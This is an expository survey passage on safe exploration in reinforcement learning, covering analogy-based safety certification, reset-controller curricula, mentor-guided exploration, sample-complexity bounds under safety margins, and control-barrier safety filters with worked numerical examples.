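A tightrope walker can prepare for a high wire by practising on a low one. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, give their agent a similar option. A designer tells it which actions in which states have similar effects, and the agent learns about a dangerous action by trying its safe counterpart. For a state and action (s, a) and a counterpart (s̃, ã), the designer supplies a limit Δ on the difference between their transition probabilities:

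$$\sum_{s'}\big|T(s,a,s')-T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s'))\big|\le\Delta$$

T gives the probability of each next state, and α matches each result of one action with the corresponding result of the other. On the two wires, α matches positions at the same distance along each wire, and Δ is zero if the wires behave identically.

The agent also starts with a safe set in which it can move freely. It knows which states are immediately dangerous, but not where its actions lead. It also knows a number τ such that every possible result of an action has a probability of at least τ, so after enough samples it can rule out results that have not occurred. It certifies an action only if every possible result leaves it with a safe way to continue and it can get back to the safe set. To be sure of expanding far enough, it needs a close counterpart for the step out and for every step of the way back.

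Roderick and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, their agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and does noticeably worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. They define that policy as the best one that can always return to the starting set, so the guarantee does not cover a safe region with no safe way back.

One grid test has a 7×7 starting island and four 5×5 islands, each across a one-cell-wide line of dangerous cells. The agent can step one cell or jump two, but 60% of the time it lands one cell to the left or right of its target. A jump to another island is safe only if the agent aims at one of the three middle cells of the shore. It can learn this by jumping in the middle of the starting island, because the designer has told it that an action has the same effect in cells within five cells of each other.

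The agent reached no unsafe states. Three standard algorithms that also used the analogies but had no safety rule averaged 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states. The safe agent also made far fewer poor choices than safe versions of standard algorithms, because it practised only what it needed for the route to the goal. It did equally well in a platform game where the height of a jump depends on the ground. There, it could learn to jump from concrete on the first island before crossing to the next.

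In both tests, the agent could already cross safely but did not know it. On the map with two islands in the first section, analogies would not help unless the agent could jump. The theory's formula also requires many samples. With 149 safe cells and τ = 0.3, the agent needs more than 9,000 samples of an action before it can certify a counterpart. The guarantee fails if the designer's analogy is wrong, for example because the concrete on the next island is wet.

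### A supervisor that resets the agent

A teacher can let a student agent practise in places where the student does not yet know how to stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, 2020) describes an automatic teacher with a library of reset controllers. When the student starts to behave dangerously, the teacher activates one of these controllers, which stops the student before it does any damage. The teacher needs working reset controllers, but it does not need to know how the environment works or how to do the task. It learns which resets to use at each stage by watching students' progress, and this sequence of resets forms the curriculum.

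A student could come to rely on the teacher to rescue it. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) explains the condition that prevents this. The student has a limit κᵢ on its own violations and a limit τᵢ on the number of interventions. If κᵢ + τᵢ ≤ κ, where κ is the original limit on violations, any policy that meets the student's limits also meets the original limit without a teacher. For example, if the original limit is 0.1 violations per episode, the student's limits could be 0.04 violations and 0.06 interventions.

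In experiments in two environments, the teacher found curricula that made learning both safe and efficient. But the teacher learns its curriculum from earlier students, so it needs training before it can help a new one. When safe regions are separate, where a reset puts the agent also matters. A reset to the starting island protects the agent while it is on that island, but the agent can explore the other island only if a reset can put it there.

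### Why an agent cannot explore everything safely

All these methods depend on knowledge that the agent did not gain by exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this is unavoidable if the agent has to do well everywhere. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position, without resets. As the first section noted, an agent stuck in a trap can still meet a standard of this kind.

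The argument assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward forever. Suppose the agent keeps returning to the shore of a channel but never wades in again after its ninth attempt. Its experience fits another environment that is identical except that a tenth attempt leads to the maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent's reward would always stay below the maximum, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts and to any behaviour that a program could describe. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such behaviour infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.

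If each attempt has at least probability ε of destroying the agent, the probability that it survives n attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero as n grows. With ε = 1%, it is less than 0.7% after 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities. They prove a similar result for agents that need to be optimal only on average over time.

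The theorem gives no time at which any of this happens, and it assumes that the agent must be optimal in every computable environment. Methods such as SafeMDP avoid the conclusion by restricting the set of environments. An agent that treats its Lipschitz constant as correct can rule out a paradise in the middle of a channel, and it aims only for the best policy in the region it can reach safely.

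An agent can also decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is an even chance that the second action will never give a reward. Trying that action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, a further attempt has an expected value below 0.46, so it should stop. But stopping gives up asymptotic optimality, because the agent would never find out if the rewards began at step 1,000.

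### Letting a mentor explore

*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post by one of the researchers about the theorem, advises leaving exploration to a person or another trusted entity. This is stricter than necessary when the agent has good reason to believe it can recover from the worst outcome, but it means the agent doesn't need to try everything itself. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that works this way.

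Mentee explores only by handing control to a mentor. At each step, it is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from watching. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best given what it knows. Its initial beliefs must give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy, and leave only a finite amount to learn. There must also be a limit to how far ahead it plans. Under these assumptions, the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero, and its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. It may do better, because it can combine what it has learned in ways that the mentor did not.

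In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step from the agent forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

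Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and its other actions have no safety guarantee, so it may enter a trap where it wrongly expects a reward. Cohen and colleagues also note that a mentor may be unable to recognise a dangerous course of action and avoid it only because it is unfamiliar. When safe regions are separate, the mentor's own route matters most. A mentor who knows a safe crossing can lead Mentee to the other region, but if the mentor stays in the first, Mentee is guaranteed only to eventually do as well as someone who never left.

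## How the safety margin sets the number of samples needed

Theorists have proved bounds on the number of samples needed that hold for every constrained decision process of a given size. These bounds depend on how much slack a policy can have under the cost limit, and they rise steeply as the slack shrinks. This slack is different from the width of a corridor, and a map can have plenty of one and very little of the other.

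### When only the final policy must be safe

Vaswani and colleagues assume that the agent learns from a simulator, where it can sample the result of any action in any state. They discount each future step by a factor γ, so with rewards of at most 1 per step the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The agent wants a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best that the cost limit allows. If that policy may exceed the limit by ε, the agent needs about

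$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for S states and A actions, the same number as with no limit at all. If the policy may not exceed the limit, the agent needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where ζ is the Slater margin, the largest slack that any policy can achieve. Apart from constants and logarithms, no algorithm can improve on either number in the worst case.

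Forbidding violations therefore multiplies the number of samples by $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$. At γ = 0.9, that factor is 100 if the safety margin ζ is 1 and 10,000 if it is 0.1. For 100 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent needs about 40 million samples if small violations are acceptable. If no violations are allowed, it needs about 4 billion with the larger margin and 400 billion with the smaller one.

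The extra factor comes from errors in estimating costs. An agent that must not exceed the limit has to aim below it by a reserve Δ at least as large as its estimation error. This reserve reduces reward. Suppose the best policy uses up the whole limit, while the most cautious policy has slack ζ. To gain a reserve of Δ, the agent can follow the cautious policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of its runs, and each of those runs may lose up to 1/(1 − γ) in reward. The average loss stays below ε only if Δ is at most ε(1 − γ)ζ.

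With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the reserve can be no larger than 0.001. The agent must then estimate costs 100 times as accurately as if it were allowed to miss the limit by 0.1. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the agent needs 10,000 times as many. The lower bound uses a family of problems in which a cost error of ε(1 − γ)ζ can make the best policy appear to break the cost limit.

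The agent does not have to know the safety margin ζ in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show that it can estimate ζ to within a factor of two from about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ additional samples.

A strict limit on failures makes the Slater margin ζ small, because costs are never negative and so no policy can have more slack than the limit b. If a failure costs 1 and the agent may fail in at most 1% of runs, ζ is at most 0.01, and at γ = 0.9 the extra factor is at least a million. With a limit of zero, ζ is also zero and the bound is infinite. These are worst cases over all problems with a given margin, and a particular map can be far easier. On the ten-cell bridge with reliable moves, an agent that remembers its falls will fall at most 20 times before it learns a route that never fails.

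The guarantee requires more samples when several limits apply at once. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the method to m limits. Its bound grows in proportion to m if small violations are acceptable and to m³ if none are, with the same dependence on the Slater margin. The cubic growth is probably not inherent, because the paper cites an earlier algorithm whose bound grows only in proportion to m, though it contains one more factor of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the earlier bound is smaller than the cubic one for four or more limits, ignoring constants.

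Most agents have no simulator that can place them in any state, so they can sample only the states that their own policies reach. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that this restriction does not have to make the worst case harder. For episodes of H steps, their algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if small violations are acceptable and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ if none are. H replaces 1/(1 − γ), and the dependence on the Slater margin ζ is the same as with a simulator.

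Their agent explores optimistically. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their estimated cost. This underestimates the total cost, so when the final policy must be strictly safe, the agent plans with a limit of b − Δ instead of b. During learning, it may still run policies that break the limit.

### When every episode must be safe

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no learner can respect the limit in every episode and still have regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The paper therefore gives the agent a safe baseline policy, as Kitamura and colleagues do. The baseline also needs some slack, because if it used up the whole limit, the agent would have no room to try anything riskier.

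Their algorithm, S-OPS, spends this slack by mixing policies. Before each episode, it picks a candidate policy that promises a high reward and computes w, the highest expected cost that the candidate could have given the data so far. If w is above the limit b, the agent tosses a weighted coin. With probability λ it runs the baseline, whose expected cost is at most $c_0$, and otherwise it runs the candidate, where

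$$\lambda=\frac{w-b}{w-c_0}$$

This choice makes the average cost $\lambda c_0+(1-\lambda)w$ exactly equal to b. The candidate runs with probability $d/(w-c_0)$, where $d=b-c_0$ is the initial margin.

Suppose a failure costs 1, the limit is 0.10 and the agent knows nothing about the candidate, so w is 1. If the baseline has an expected cost of 0.09, the initial margin is 0.01 and the agent can run the candidate in about one episode in 91. If the baseline never fails, the margin is 0.10 and the agent can run the candidate in one episode in ten. The agent therefore collects data on the candidate about nine times as fast with the second baseline.

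This guarantee holds on average over the coin toss, so the agent may be almost certain to fail in the episodes that the candidate runs. An agent with a limit of 0.10 could fail 100,000 times in a million episodes and still, by the theorem's definition, respect the limit in every episode. The method is therefore better suited to limiting energy use or wear than to limiting failures that destroy the agent.

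### Finding a roomier baseline first

A designer's baseline may have much less slack than the safest policy available. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, worked out how regret depends on both the initial margin d and the Slater margin, which they call ρ. Over T episodes, their algorithm MA-OPS has regret of order

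$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho}$$

and respects the limit in every episode with high probability. They also prove that no algorithm with this safety guarantee can do better, apart from logarithms and factors that do not involve T, d or ρ.

Older bounds divide √T by d instead of ρ. The table compares the bounds for a million episodes with d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, ignoring constants and problem size. OptPess-LP and DOPE+ are earlier algorithms for problems with fixed average rewards. S-OPS and MA-OPS also allow rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes.

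| Algorithm | Order of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S-OPS, original analysis | √T/d² | 10,000,000 |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE+ | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi's analysis | √T/d | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 2,200 |

MA-OPS first searches for a better baseline, ignoring reward. It finds the policy that would have the largest margin if costs were as low as the data allow, then recalculates that policy's margin assuming costs are as high as the data allow. If this pessimistic figure is at least half the optimistic one, the policy's true margin is at least ρ/2, and the agent adopts it as the new baseline. Otherwise, the agent runs the policy, mixed with the original baseline by the same coin toss as before, and repeats the calculation with the new data. If the original baseline already has half the largest possible margin, the agent keeps it. The agent then runs S-OPS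 with the chosen baseline.

The search is worthwhile because it happens only once, while a baseline with a small safety margin slows all later learning. In the example, the search takes about 1/(dρ) = 200 episodes. Only about 1/ρ² = 4 of these run an exploratory policy, and the rest run the original baseline to keep the average cost down. The search reduces the term that grows with T from 100,000 to 2,000. According to the two formulas, the search is worthwhile once √T exceeds 1/(ρ − d). That happens almost immediately here, but it would take a million episodes if ρ were only 0.011.

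No safe learner can avoid the episodes that the search requires. Zuo and Stradi construct two problems that look the same at first but differ in which action has the large margin. A policy that is safe in both can give the promising actions a total probability of only about d/ρ, and each trial of such an action provides information of order ρ². The agent therefore gains only about dρ of information per episode and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the problems apart.

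The numbers in the example show how regret scales with the margins and are not forecasts. The full bounds also depend on the episode length and the numbers of states and actions. They count each cell separately at every time step, so a map with ten cells and ten-step episodes has about 100 states. With four actions, the bound on the search alone is about 800 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a run of a million episodes on this map.

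A designer who has no safe policy to start from can still limit the total violation. Stradi and colleagues give an algorithm that first learns a safe baseline, breaking the safety limit as it learns. Apart from logarithmic factors, its total violation does not grow with T, but it is of order 1/ρ⁴, which is 16 for ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 for ρ = 0.1, ignoring constants.

### The shape of the safe set

A margin is a single number, so it doesn't describe the shape of the safe set. *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) studies how shape affects learning in a bandit problem, which has no states to move between. In each round, the agent picks an action and sees a noisy response made up of several numbers. The response is an unknown linear function of the action and must stay inside a known safe set. The reward is a known function of the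 response.

Because the agent is unsure what response an action will produce, it has to aim for points some distance inside the set. This is the erosion described earlier, applied to responses instead of positions. For a set D, let $D_\Delta$ be the points that remain safe when an error of size Δ pushes them in any direction. The maximum shrinkage is the largest Δ for which any such points exist, and so measures the set's inner width. The sharpness is the greatest distance from a point of the original set to the nearest point of the shrunken one:

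$$\text{Sharp}_D(\Delta)=\sup_{x\in D}\ \inf_{y\in D_\Delta}\|x-y\|$$

Shrinking a disc by Δ moves its edge inwards by Δ. If a flat set has a corner with angle θ, the tip moves by Δ/sin(θ/2), which is 1.4Δ for a right angle and 11.5Δ for a 10-degree angle. An agent whose best response lies in a narrow corner therefore loses much more reward to the same uncertainty.

The regret bound of Hutchinson and colleagues follows from this loss. The agent spends the first n rounds on random actions that it knows to be safe, at a cost proportional to n. Its remaining uncertainty is then of order 1/√n, so in each later round it may miss the best response by about the sharpness at that value. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the total regret is

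$$n+T\cdot\text{Sharp}_D(1/\sqrt n)$$

If the sharpness grows in proportion to Δ, the second term is T/√n. The best n is then about $T^{2/3}$, and the regret is of the same order. For a million rounds, each of the two terms is 10,000.

Hutchinson and colleagues prove this rate for every set in which each point belongs to some polytope (a solid with flat faces) that lies inside the set and has some volume. This includes all bounded, closed convex sets with an interior and many other sets, but not a set that narrows to a cusp. Suppose that, at distance x from its tip, the safe set extends x² to either side of its centre line. Shrinking it by Δ removes a length of about √Δ from the tip, which is far more than Δ when Δ is small. The formula then gives regret of order $T^{4/5}$, or about 63,000 for each term after a million rounds.

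Hutchinson and colleagues used a simulation with three three-dimensional sets to test the effect of sharpness. Each set was an octahedron that reached 10 units from the centre along two axes and 10, 20 or 30 units along the third. Stretching the third axis sharpened the corner at its end, where the researchers placed the best response. They ran six trials per set, and in each trial the agent explored for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds and then acted for the rest. They concluded that sharpness affects regret.

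They describe the three sets as having the same maximum shrinkage in ordinary distance, but the maximum is the same only if distance is the sum of the changes along the axes. In ordinary distance, the maximum shrinkage, or inner radius, is about 5.8 for the first set, 6.7 for the second and 6.9 for the third. This difference favours the sharper sets, so it does not undermine the conclusion. A greater problem is that stretching the corner also raises the best possible reward from 10 to 20 and 30. Shrinking the sets by 1 unit moves the tip by 1.7, 3.0 and 4.4 units, which is 17%, 15% and 15% of each set's best reward. The theory gives good reason to expect sharp corners to make the problem harder, but this experiment can't separate their effect from that of large rewards.

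The $T^{2/3}$ rate may also be due more to the algorithm than to the problem. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) found the same rate for a bandit with a linear safety limit when the best action lies exactly on the limit, and left open whether it could be improved. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) gives a modified algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ in that setting. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) also reached a rate of $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, with linear safety limits in every round. This matches the known rate for the same kind of algorithm without a safety limit.

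### When safety adds almost nothing

One theoretical result seems to contradict the idea that small safety margins require many samples. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies an agent that explores before it knows its task and must stay within a cost limit in every episode of exploration. The agent then receives a reward function and a new cost limit, and must find a nearly optimal safe policy without exploring further.

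The agent runs only a safe baseline policy until its model predicts the baseline's cost accurately enough. After that, it runs the policy with the most model uncertainty among those whose worst plausible cost is within the limit. It stops when that uncertainty is small.

With total reward and total cost scaled to at most 1 per episode, the best known method without a safety limit needs about $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If only the exploration has to be safe, the number becomes

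$$\frac{HS^2A}{\rho^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

where ρ is the Slater margin and d the baseline's slack, as before. The "nearly no additional" in the title treats both margins as constants. For fixed margins, the number of episodes grows with S, A, H and 1/ε just as it does without a limit.

The increase can be large. With ρ = 0.5, d = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the agent needs about 400 times as many episodes as it would without a safety limit. With the same ρ and d but ε = 0.001, it needs about four times as many, because reaching that accuracy already takes far more data than exploring safely from a baseline with little room. If the later task has its own cost limit, the 1/ε² term is also multiplied by the inverse square of that task's Slater margin. The result is therefore consistent with the bounds of Vaswani and colleagues, which also grow as the margin shrinks.

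The proof also relies on mixing risky policies with the baseline. Any policy becomes acceptable if the agent follows it rarely enough and follows the baseline the rest of the time, so the agent can learn even about very risky behaviour. Huang and colleagues show that once the model is accurate for every policy within the limit, it is also fairly accurate for every other policy, with an error larger by a factor of about 1/d. This argument needs a limit on expected cost that is above zero and a known baseline with some slack. SafeMDP instead guarantees, with high probability, that the agent never enters an unsafe state. That requirement rules out even rare use of a policy that would enter one, so an agent bound by it cannot use Huang and colleagues' result to explore with few samples.

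### Why these margins do not measure width

The definitions imply that none of these sample bounds measures the width of a corridor, though none of the papers proves this. The Slater margin depends on the safest policy, regardless of what that policy achieves, and the safest policy is often to stay at home. Stradi and colleagues justify assuming a known baseline by noting that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint.

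The four example maps (the open field, the cliff edge, the bridge and the islands) show the problem. On each map, moves are reliable, so an agent that paces between two neighbouring safe cells never fails. Its expected cost is zero, so the Slater margin equals the limit b. If the agent starts with pacing as its baseline, the initial margin is also b. For the same episode length, the only term in the bound that differs between the maps is the number of states, S. The field has about ten times as many safe cells as the bridge, so a bound proportional to S implies that the bridge needs about a tenth as many samples.

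The slack of the best safe action, which Amani and colleagues call the safety gap, is a better measure. Their algorithm starts with random actions from a small set known to be safe and continues until it can certify the best action. The length of this phase scales with the inverse square of the gap. If the gap is positive and known in advance, regret then grows at the usual rate of √T, up to logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi point out that the gap can be zero even when a baseline has plenty of slack.

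On the earlier 20-cell bridge with occasional sideways pushes, a careful agent falls on about 18% of crossings if the bridge is one cell wide and about 0.1% if it is three cells wide. If the limit is a 20% chance of failure per episode, an agent that stays off the bridge has a slack of 0.20 in both cases, so the Slater margin is the same. Crossing has a slack of about 0.018 on the narrow bridge and 0.199 on the wide one. If the inverse-square rule carried over from bandits to routes, the narrow bridge would require about 120 times as much initial exploration. Nobody has shown that it does, since an agent in a bandit problem can choose any action immediately, without having to travel.

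If moves are reliable, even this measure doesn't work when it counts failures. A perfect crossing then has no chance of failure, so its slack is b however wide the bridge is. The designer has to measure slack in a quantity that changes with position, such as the distance to the nearest drop. The corridor calculation for SafeMDP used such a quantity and gave the same inverse-square pattern.

Sharpness has a similar limitation. If a safe set consists of two large rooms joined by a long corridor, an erosion that closes the corridor makes the sharpness jump to at least half the corridor's length, so the measure does detect the corridor. But the agent of Hutchinson and colleagues, like SafeOpt, can go from one room to the other without passing through the corridor, so losing the corridor matters only if the best response lies there.

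No policy can reach the goal on the map with two islands, and the slack does not indicate this. Regret compares the agent only with the best policy within the limit, so an agent that stays on the starting island forever can have a regret of zero.

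## Safety filters in tight spaces

A safety filter checks each action a learner proposes before the agent takes it. The filter allows the action if the agent would still have a safe way to continue afterwards, and otherwise corrects or replaces it. SOOPER and the recovery policies described earlier work this way. The learner can be any algorithm, because the filter intercepts its dangerous proposals. In a corridor, more of the proposals are dangerous, and a small error in the filter can block the way through. The filter may even keep the agent safe by stopping it from moving at all.

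### What a filter needs to know

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect filter. Let Ω* be the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the agent forever. It leaves out dead ends as well as hazards. An action is safe if every state it might lead to lies in Ω*. If $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe actions in state s, a perfect filter φ satisfies

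$$\phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ if } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s),\qquad \phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a learner on a grid proposes one of its four moves at random at each step, and every move goes in the intended direction. A perfect filter changes none of its proposals in the open, a quarter at a cliff edge, and half on a bridge one cell wide.

Value-based filters approximate Ω* with a function that gives, for each state, the smallest safety margin the agent would ever have if it acted as safely as possible from then on. The filter allows an action if this value stays above a threshold. The function has to be computed over the whole state space. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods fail beyond about six continuous state variables, so larger systems need a neural network to approximate it.

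A rollout-based filter simulates one path, the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action if that path reaches a known safe state without failure. It needs an accurate model and a fallback that works, but not a map of every safe state.

Barrier-function filters limit how fast the agent may approach danger, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains. The designer supplies a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and a model of how actions change the state. The filter then picks the action closest to the proposal for which

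$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -\alpha(h)$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose h is the distance to the nearest wall in metres and α(h) = h per second. A robot 1 m from a wall may approach it at up to 1 m/s, and a robot 10 cm away at up to 10 cm/s. At a forward speed of 2 m/s, the filter therefore corrects any heading more than 30 degrees off the line of a corridor with 1 m of clearance. With 10 cm of clearance, it corrects any heading more than about 3 degrees off. Many of these headings would have been safe for a robot that could turn in time, so this filter is stricter than a perfect one.

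When a filter works on a finite set of states, such as a grid, researchers usually call it a shield. The filters in the lava-grid experiments described earlier are shields.

### Why it helps to be able to stop

The simplest fallback is to stop. If a robot can brake within 1 m, its filter only has to confirm that the next metre or so is clear. The robot can then enter an unmapped corridor and explore it from the inside, losing only time if there is no exit.

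An aircraft that cannot hover has to circle instead. At 15 m/s and a bank angle of 45 degrees, its circle is about 46 m across, so it has no fallback in a canyon 30 m wide. Its filter can let it enter and explore the canyon only if the whole canyon is already known to be clear and to lead somewhere wide enough to circle.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar difference between two simulated tasks. A running robot with a speed limit could slow down by doing nothing. Doing nothing was not enough to keep an aircraft's pitch angle below its limit, and the aircraft's filter depended on a learned backup policy.

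A backup manoeuvre also restricts where the learner may go. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) explains that filters with a backup usually judge an action by whether the backup would succeed, not by whether the learner's own plan would. Suppose a car's backup is to brake in a straight line, which would take it into the outer wall if used in the middle of a narrow bend. Model predictive shielding checks whether the car would stay safe if it followed the learner's action for one control interval and then switched to the backup. It therefore stops the car before the bend, even if the learner would have steered through safely.

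Another method, gatekeeper, tests many possible times for switching to the backup and picks the latest that works. It lets the car enter the bend if the learner's plan takes the car to a straight stretch, where braking works again, within the time the filter looks ahead. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learner act in every state where model predictive shielding does. But gatekeeper has to predict the learner's actions through the whole bend, which is difficult if the learner is exploring at random.

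### How a cautious filter closes a passage

A filter's safe set must not include unsafe states, so designers simplify on the cautious side, and each simplification uses up width. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, keep a model car between the left and right edges of a road. The car is 16 cm long and 8 cm wide, and the filter covers it with a row of equal circles because distances to circles are easy to compute. With n circles, each needs a radius of

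$$r=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\text{length}}{2n}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\text{width}}{2}\Big)^2}$$

The filter treats the car as 17.9 cm wide when one circle represents it and 9.6 cm wide when three circles do. In a passage 15 cm wide, the real car has 7 cm of clearance, and the three-circle version has 5.4 cm. With one circle, the filter would always keep the car out.

Xu and colleagues used three circles, and their roads had two lanes, each 15 cm wide. A deliberately undertrained policy hit the road's edges between 7 and 29 times per 30-second run, depending on the map, but never hit them when the filter was on. The car could accelerate at up to 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity, so the filter had unusually strong control over it. Xu and colleagues warn that if a road narrows abruptly, there may be no action that satisfies the filter's conditions, especially when the limits on steering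 and acceleration are tight. The filter then needs a fallback of its own.

### Filters that hold the agent still

A filter can also stop an agent where there is plenty of room. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied a robot that moves so as to reduce a function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. A barrier function keeps the robot out of an obstacle. The controller must satisfy the safety constraint but can relax the requirement to reduce V. Where the quickest way to reduce V leads straight into the obstacle, the filter cancels the whole movement and the robot stops.

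In their example, the goal is at (0, 0), the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred on (0, 3), and $V=3x_1^2+\tfrac12x_2^2$. The robot can come to rest at (0, 4.5), on the far side of the disc from the goal. To see why it stays there, suppose it slides a small distance s around the disc. It moves sideways by s and about s²/3 closer to the goal, so V changes by

$$3s^2-1.5s^2=+1.5s^2$$

Sliding either way increases V, so the robot returns to the resting point. If V weighted both directions equally, with ½ in place of 3, sliding would change V by −s², and the slightest push would send the robot around the disc. Reis and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, which compares the curvature of V with that of the obstacle.

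The same calculation suggests that corridors are worse. If a flat wall is between the robot and the goal, sliding along it brings the robot no closer in the $x_2$ direction, so the resting point is stable under either weighting. A wall that curves towards the robot, like the outer side of a bend, makes the resting point even more stable.

To remove the resting points, Reis and colleagues rotate V around the goal as the robot moves and add a constraint that prevents V from pointing straight into the obstacle near its edge. They prove that no resting points remain on the boundary if h is convex and the robot can accelerate or move in every direction. In simulation, every path then reached the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates the resting points for a broader class of systems and proposes a different change to the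 controller.

Later theory shows limits to what better tuning can achieve. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) add a filter to a controller that would reach the goal from anywhere if there were no obstacles. They show that the unwanted resting points lie on the boundary of the safe set and that their locations do not depend on the choice of h or α. In systems with two state variables, a bounded obstacle always creates an odd number of these points, so there is at least one. A single one is a saddle point, which holds the agent only if it arrives from exactly the right direction. But Mestres and colleagues construct a nonconvex obstacle that creates a stable resting point for every such controller.

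The usual way to resolve a deadlock is to change the commands that the learner or planner sends to the filter and leave the filter on. In *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), vehicles that had to avoid each other became deadlocked with every barrier method tested. Some then drifted into states for which nobody had checked the filter, and collided. The solution was to detect the deadlock and command the vehicles to turn away from each other, with the filter still checking every command. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) instead change the filter itself, adding a requirement that the system converge on its target.

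### A drone in narrow mazes

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, November 2026) tested a safety filter on a drone in simulated indoor mazes. A planner with a map gives the drone a route and covers the route with overlapping cells, each of which limits the drone's position and velocity. A learned policy takes 32 laser distance readings, the drone's velocity and the next waypoint as input, and proposes an acceleration ten times a second. The filter moves each proposal into an ellipse of accelerations that keep the drone inside its current cell.

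Before training, every flight without the filter hit a wall. With the filter, the untrained policy never hit a wall, but it never reached the goal either, because the filter could not navigate for it.

Findeisen and colleagues then trained policies to imitate an expert controller that used the map. They trained some policies with the filter in place and others without it. The table gives the number of arrivals in 108 flights through six unfamiliar narrow mazes. Nearly all the other flights ran out of time.

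| Training examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained with filter, filter off | Trained without filter, filter added | Trained without filter, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 (6 hit a wall) | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

With 10,000 examples, training with the filter produced 102 arrivals, compared with 60 when the filter was added afterwards. With more data, adding the filter afterwards did slightly better, but the evidence for this reversal is weak. Every number in the table is a multiple of six, and each policy flew each maze from six starting states, so all six flights most likely succeeded or failed together. Each entry would then reflect only about 18 independent results. Counted this way, training with the filter had 17 successes against 10 in the first comparison, and 15 against 17 and 16 against 17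 in the later ones.

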